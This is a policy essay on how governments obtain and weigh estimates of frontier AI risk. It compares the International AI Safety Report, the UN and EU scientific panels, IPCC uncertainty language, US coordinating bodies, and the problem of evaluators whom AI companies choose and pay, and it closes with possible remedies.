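Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, report little expert consensus on which is most likely, and give no probabilities. An official could use the scenarios to find policies that make sense in all of them, such as better reporting of AI incidents. They are much less useful for judging a policy that is worthwhile in only one. If a licensing system costs 10 and prevents a loss of 40, but only if progress accelerates, it is worthwhile when the chance of acceleration is above 25%. The official can't tell whether it is, because "plausible"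 could mean 3% or 40%.

The scenarios are more useful if officials check them against new evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite METR's finding that AI could complete 30-minute software tasks with 80% success, and that this length was doubling every seven months. A working month of 160 hours is 320 times as long, which would take 8.3 doublings, or about 58 months. Counting from the end of 2025, AI would manage month-long tasks in late 2030. In July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gave a doubling time of four to seven months. At four months, AI would manage month-long tasks in autumn 2028.

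These are crude extrapolations from one kind of task, but new measurements can show which is more accurate. At least one version of the scenario in which progress stalls, where gains stop after 2025, already looks less likely than it did in February. METR reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

Bengio and colleagues are more precise about whether AI could greatly speed up AI research. They cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters, gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. The 18% is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since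 the experts had already said 20%.

An official can do much more with this passage, because it defines the event and gives each group's estimate. Both groups' estimates support a policy that is worthwhile above 5%, and the disagreement matters only if the threshold is between 8% and 20%. The 18% also suggests what to test next, since much of the gap may come from doubt that AI will soon be able to do month-long research projects. That isn't certain, because Bengio and colleagues don't give the experts' answer under the same assumption. They mention some reasons for doubt, such as the time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm is better, but don't connect them to either group. They also leave out how many people answered and how widely each group's answers varied.

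The report had more than 100 contributors, but the same part of it still contains an apparent inconsistency. According to a summary box, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. The text below it puts the increase at about 3,000-fold if computing power keeps growing fivefold a year. Since 5³ is 125 and 5⁵ is 3,125, the two figures may cover three and five years of the same growth. An official who read only the box would plan for about one twenty-fifth of the increase given in the text.

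### The UN and EU panels

The UN panel, like the International AI Safety Report, summarises research for governments. The EU panel helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40, some from private companies | 60, none with ties to an AI provider that could affect their independence |
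| Selection | The Secretary-General proposes a shortlist and member states appoint | The Commission appoints after an open call |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Main output | An annual report | Advice, and alerts about risky models |
| Known public output by December 2026 | A preliminary report | No alert or opinion |

The UN General Assembly approved the members of its panel by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

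The UN Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. Its preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point, but sets no threshold for consensus. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that this obscured the disagreements one would expect among 40 experts from different fields and regions. They asked the panel to publish competing views, the basis for each, and how it makes decisions when members disagree. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so her criticism did not stem from opposition to the idea.

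Governments had left this problem unsolved when they founded the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that they couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should settle its working methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested notes of dissent and a separate advisory council that could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. The notes would have helped readers, but the vote could have let political appointees overrule the scientists, depending on who sat on the council.

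The UN report and the International AI Safety Report don't independently confirm each other. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Both reports also use research on how quickly the length of tasks AI can do is doubling, so a flaw in that research would affect them both.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets more detailed rules for the EU panel. The panel can have at most 60 members. If enough qualified people apply, the EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein each get between one and three members. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June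 2026.

The panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". One sign of systemic risk is the use of more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, seek changes from the company or close the alert without action.

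An alert needs votes from a majority of all members, or 31 of 60. Like the median in the earthquake studies, a majority vote ignores how strongly the minority disagrees. If ten biosecurity specialists on the panel are sure that a model is dangerous, they still need 21 other members to agree. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if one third of the members, or 20, support the request.

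The difference between 20 votes and 31 could matter a lot. If a danger is hard to recognise and each member has an independent 40% chance of seeing it, the chance of at least 31 votes is about 4%, but the chance of at least 20 is nearly 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real members would influence one another. A request for information, which needs only 20 votes, is therefore a more realistic first step for a worried minority, although the AI Office can refuse it.

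Even if the AI Office grants the request, only the panel member in charge of the task and up to two contributors can see the answer. If the panel later voted on an alert based on that information, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would have to rely on their colleagues' account. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it also means that the 31 votes would reflect fewer independent judgements than they appear to.

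The regulation doesn't require the panel to publish minority views or how many members voted each way. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but alerts are not on the list of what it must publish. The panel could fill these gaps in its rules of procedure, but it needs its secretariat's agreement to adopt them. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, helps to run that secretariat and so has a say in the rules for issuing them.

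### The ice missing from the 2007 sea-level range

In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm between 1980–1999 and the 2090s. That range left out a possible rapid increase in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Existing models did not capture the process well, and the IPCC's scientists could not agree on an estimate from the published research.

The summary for policymakers disclosed the omission. It warned that larger rises could not be excluded, and that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher if ice flow increased in line with temperature. But a planner who used 59 cm as the worst case without reading the warning would have ignored one of the processes most likely to cause a larger rise.

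The IPCC has separate scales for likelihood and confidence, much as American intelligence agencies do. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Since 2010, authors have based confidence on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. A contested finding therefore gets a lower confidence level, but readers still can't tell who disagrees or why.

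Neither scale could solve the problem in 2007, because that year's report had no agreed figure for rapid ice flow to apply them to. The 2013 report added some faster ice flow to its main range, which now reached 82 cm for the highest emissions. The range covered 90% of the models' results, but the report called it only "likely", to allow for what the models might have missed. It also said that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre.

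The 2021 report gave a likely range that reached about 1 m by 2100 for very high emissions. It separately stated, with "low confidence", that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out because of uncertainty about the ice sheets. Engineers could use the likely range for a car park and the higher figure for a nuclear plant. Better science made some of this possible, but the report's authors had also found a way to report an outcome they couldn't agree on.

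The International AI Safety Report has almost the opposite weakness, since it includes the extreme scenario but gives no probability for it. Bengio and colleagues could follow the IPCC's 2021 example by giving a likely range for progress and then describing acceleration beyond that range. They could label that scenario low confidence and report each forecaster's probability for it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

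Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, using his preferred name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the task force, which coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. Two people from outside government, David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, also take part.

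The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. It will also review how the government hears about hacks and other incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing powers.

Senior officials are well placed to coordinate a response because they can tell each agency what to do and make sure it happens. Estimating what a model can do and how much harm might follow is a separate task, and the estimate should not depend on the response the government would prefer. Senior officials are badly placed to make it because it may show that their own policy is wrong.

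Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton, in an interview on 30 September before the review began, rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. Under its charter, the Force must address threats without overregulating, and officials said it would leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk. A government is entitled to choose these policies, but if the Force finds the risks manageable, readers won't know whether it based that finding on the evidence or on the policy.

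The Force could avoid this problem by getting its estimates from others. As director of national intelligence, Clayton already oversees agencies whose rules require them to report significant differences in judgement. He could ask the NSA, CAISI and outside evaluators for separate estimates and, as far as secrecy allows, publish them alongside the Force's recommendations.

A second coordinating body followed in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a Justice Department group that will organise the department's AI cases and be its main contact with the Force. The group should help prosecutors avoid duplicating one another's work, but its listed tasks do not include estimating what models can do.

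### Authority and secrecy against capture and delay

A single international body can have authority that no national institute has. Small countries also need one, because most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, according to a United Nations report. But the body's authority depends on which governments accept it. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the same report, and it voted against the UN panel. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also does not list it among the nominating countries. The government with the most power over leading AI companies may therefore feel little obligation to listen to either the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report.

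Secrecy and a shortage of experts are better arguments for having one body, as they were for evidence on biological weapons. The EU panel also shows the advantage of sending alerts to one office that must respond by a deadline. The UN report is for all member states, so none of them has to answer it.

Anyone who wants to influence the advice also has only one body to target. The UN panel names its funders, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it doesn't disclose the amounts or conditions, or its members' individual interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. UK AISI, itself an evaluator, jointly runs the International AI Safety Report's secretariat with Mila, a Canadian research institute, though the writers' control over the content offers some protection. The EU's rules protect its panel better from companies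 than from the Commission. They bar experts whose ties to AI providers could affect their independence, but the Commission chooses the members, the chair and the people who lead each task.

Delay is harder to avoid. Applications for the EU panel closed in September 2025, but the Commission appointed its members more than eight months later. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 covered only evidence from before December 2025. United Nations University (2025) noted that technologies like AI need faster reporting than traditional consensus panels have provided. The UN panel plans short briefs between its annual reports, which should help with gradual changes. But the order against Claude Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, and officials needed evidence about that model within hours.

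A single body can receive warnings from several sources. The AI Office could receive estimates from several evaluators and still be responsible for answering them within two weeks. The EU panel would have more evidence when it votes, and a minority that lost the vote could cite a published estimate that supported its concern.

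## Evaluators chosen and paid by AI companies

Estimates from several evaluators would be much less useful to the EU's AI Office if AI companies had decided which evaluators to hire and which reports to release. This is the main objection to separate assessment. A company can hire the evaluator it expects to be lenient. Evaluators who all depend on the same few companies may also agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the model.

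Suppose a model is dangerous and each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of missing the danger. If the company privately consults four evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report, the danger stays hidden whenever at least one of them misses it. The chance of that is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

If all four evaluators publish, the chance that they all miss the dangerous capability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. More evaluators therefore make a government safer if it sees every report, but less safe if the company decides which reports it sees.

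Agreement between evaluators can mislead in the same way. A company that consults four evaluators has an 18% chance of collecting at least two favourable reports on this dangerous model. A reader who thinks it consulted only those two would put the chance at 4%. If the evaluators always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 20% in all of these cases, and consulting more evaluators would not change it.

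It is hard to find out whether AI companies shop for evaluators like this, because outsiders can't see evaluations that go unpublished. Companies have a lot of freedom over whether to be evaluated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decided that a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A company with that freedom can ask for a review only when it expects a good result.

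### Who chooses, who pays and who gets the report

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It has four layers: the company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outsider does the same, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

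The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so each company needs only one. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the companies will meet to set standards themselves. The four commitments don't require anyone to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government.

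Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

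The accord also gives the outsider a narrow task, which is to judge whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This doesn't involve estimating dangerous capabilities, and a company's controls could work as intended while the company underestimates what its model can do.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. From 2028 it will apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have revenue above $500 million a year. The company hires the auditor. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company, which presumably rules out investments but not the audit fee.

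Lawyers disagree about which version of the audit report Illinois officials will receive. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the company must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Hunton describes a single summarised and redacted report, which the company publishes and sends to the state. If Hunton is right, officials will know no more about the audit than the public does. But they will also get quarterly summaries of the company's own assessments of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

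The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with its own published safety framework. If the framework sets a weak capability threshold, an honest auditor can report full compliance. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses whether firms are able to do the audits, but TechNet's point was that two capable auditors could apply different standards. A company would then have a reason to look for the more lenient auditor.

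In its original 2025 version, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given companies some protection from lawsuits if their models passed. Companies would have chosen whether to seek a certificate and from which body, so certifiers competing for customers would have had a reason to be lenient. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. These measures could expose a bad auditor but would not stop a company from choosing a lenient one, and neither bill's 2025 version required a second opinion.

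Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders much deeper access than an ordinary audit gives. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to host a review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". In mid-September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for this role. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

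| | Who chooses the outsider? | Who pays? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Not stated | A committee of the company's board |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | The public and the state, at least in redacted form |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Not stated | Depends on the agreement |

None of the three is known to require a second opinion or the publication of dissent. Under the accord, disputes between an auditor and a company go to the company's own board. In Illinois, the public should at least see the auditor's view, though the company could redact the reasons for it.

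### What evaluators say about their position

Evaluators have little bargaining power even when nobody tries to influence their conclusions. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, so it cut back its assessment, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Illinois law requires audits of compliance rather than tests of each model, so it won't do this.

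METR takes no payment from AI companies but has admitted that it needs good relations with them. It disclosed in one report that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with them. METR could lose access if it is harsh, much as Accenture could lose business.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the main outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. Critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long warned about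 AI.

People who want much stricter control of AI have made a similar complaint. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators are not independent of AI companies and that their work takes the burden of proof off those companies. Neither complaint shows that any particular estimate is wrong, but a government that distrusts an evaluator may ignore its dissent, however good the evidence.

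Some closeness between evaluators and AI companies is hard to avoid. Only a few dozen organisations do this work, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths. Excluding everyone with a connection to the companies could leave a government with independent evaluators who don't know how to get the best performance from a model.

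Financial ties also make evaluators less varied than one would expect from their number. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that AI companies cited in 75 reports on their models. The companies did 68% of these evaluations themselves. Different companies repeatedly cited work by the same outside organisations, some of which received money from companies they helped to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplied much of the money. Shared funders make evaluators more likely to study the same threats and neglect others, though two teams with the same donor can still use quite different tests.

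### Auditors in Gujarat and credit ratings

The best evidence that audit results are affected when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists conducted with the regulator at 473 factories.

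The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent teams checked the readings by measuring some of the same chimneys again soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

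Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent checks found that 59% did, so at least 88% of the violators must have received a clean report. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which poor equipment would not easily explain. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as within the limit. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the reduction.

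Because the researchers chose at random which plants used the new system, the system almost certainly caused these changes. But they introduced most of its parts together, so the experiment can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would have achieved without central payment or repeat measurements. A regulator that could punish plants also read the reports, and honest reports might have changed little if nobody had acted on them.

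Some AI audits could copy this design quite closely. A second team can repeat a hacking test on the same version of a model, or try again to get past the same monitoring software. It can't check in the same way whether a model would help someone carry out a real biological attack. An evaluator could report every score honestly and still interpret them leniently.

Credit ratings give a more direct test of whether adding another evaluator helps. Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the American market until a third, Fitch, became a serious competitor. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries where Fitch had gained more of the market with industries where it had gained less. Where Fitch was stronger, the two older agencies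 gave higher ratings. Their ratings were also less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well.

This fits the fear that evaluators who compete for customers become lenient, but the study was not an experiment, and Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Kee-Hong Bae and two colleagues re-examined the question in 2015 and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they allowed for differences between industries. Rating agencies also earn fees from the companies they rate, whereas METR does not. They are therefore more like the firms that will compete for audits in Illinois than like today's non-profit evaluators.

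### Whether companies act on evaluators' findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for signs that outside evaluations had changed anything. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 of the findings as potential safety hazards in an identifiable model or company, and 179 of those met their test for significant risk.

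For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, especially if an announcement would help attackers, or may credit its own staff. But when a company says nothing, a minister can't tell whether it fixed the weakness, and an evaluator gets no help in judging whether the criticism was right. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote two of the papers that call for stronger outside assessment.

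In Gujarat, better reports led to less pollution because plants expected the regulator to respond. The Belfer figures suggest that AI evaluators mostly lack this support. Choosing evaluators more fairly would improve their reports, but it might not change what companies do unless someone requires them to answer each serious finding.

### Possible remedies and what they would cost

The easiest way to limit shopping for evaluators would be to require companies to disclose every evaluator they engage. A company would register each evaluation before it starts, as medical researchers register trials, and later publish the result or explain why there isn't one. In the example at the start of this section, readers would then know that the two favourable reports came from a group of four. The main drawback is that companies might commission fewer evaluations, or ask for informal advice that they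 don't have to register. The Illinois law will require large developers to describe how far outsiders were involved in their risk assessments. These descriptions could become such a register if the state also required companies to name evaluators whose reports were never published.

Having a third party assign evaluators would go further, because companies would no longer choose their own. This would require several qualified evaluators for each kind of risk, and biology may not have enough. Whoever keeps the list of eligible evaluators would also gain influence over the advice. White House officials who distrust METR could leave it off the list, and a company could lobby to keep a strict evaluator off. A body that used fixed criteria and published its reasons for each exclusion would reduce this danger, but setting one up would take time and probably require a law.

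Pooled funding would remove an evaluator's fear of losing a client. Companies could pay into a common fund according to their revenue, and the fund could pay evaluators a set rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends urgently exploring payment models of this general kind. But someone would have to decide how much work each model needs, and a fixed fee can encourage an evaluator to do as little as possible. Pooled funding also wouldn't help METR much, because METR depends on companies for access rather than fees. Such an evaluator needs a right of access that a company can't withdraw after a harsh report.

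Publication rights would protect evaluators from vetoes like the one Anthropic held over METR's 2026 reviews. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but the evaluator would control the rest of the text and say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Companies would face a greater risk of lawsuits and lost trade secrets, so they might show less to an evaluator they admit voluntarily. The right therefore works best where companies are required to grant access.

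Evaluators have started to set common minimum standards. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. It includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest, and notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR could report that SecureBio had four days for its evaluation because SecureBio had disclosed this under AEF-1. The disclosure didn't get SecureBio more time, because OpenAI controlled the schedule. If all evaluators refused to work in less than 20 days, companies would have to wait or release models without them, and releasing models that way is currently lawful.

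Standards for methods are riskier, because evaluators who must all use the same tests will make the same errors. It would be safer to standardise time, access and disclosure, and let evaluators choose their own tasks and ways of eliciting performance.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. The United States has a similar body for the auditors of company accounts. The proposed body could copy Gujarat's repeat measurements by having a second team redo a random fifth of evaluations. An evaluator who slanted ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. Each check would need its own access to the model and could take weeks of expert time, so in many cases the body would have to retest after release. A retest after release would be too late to stop a dangerous open-weight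 model, but it would give evaluators a reason to report honestly on the next model.
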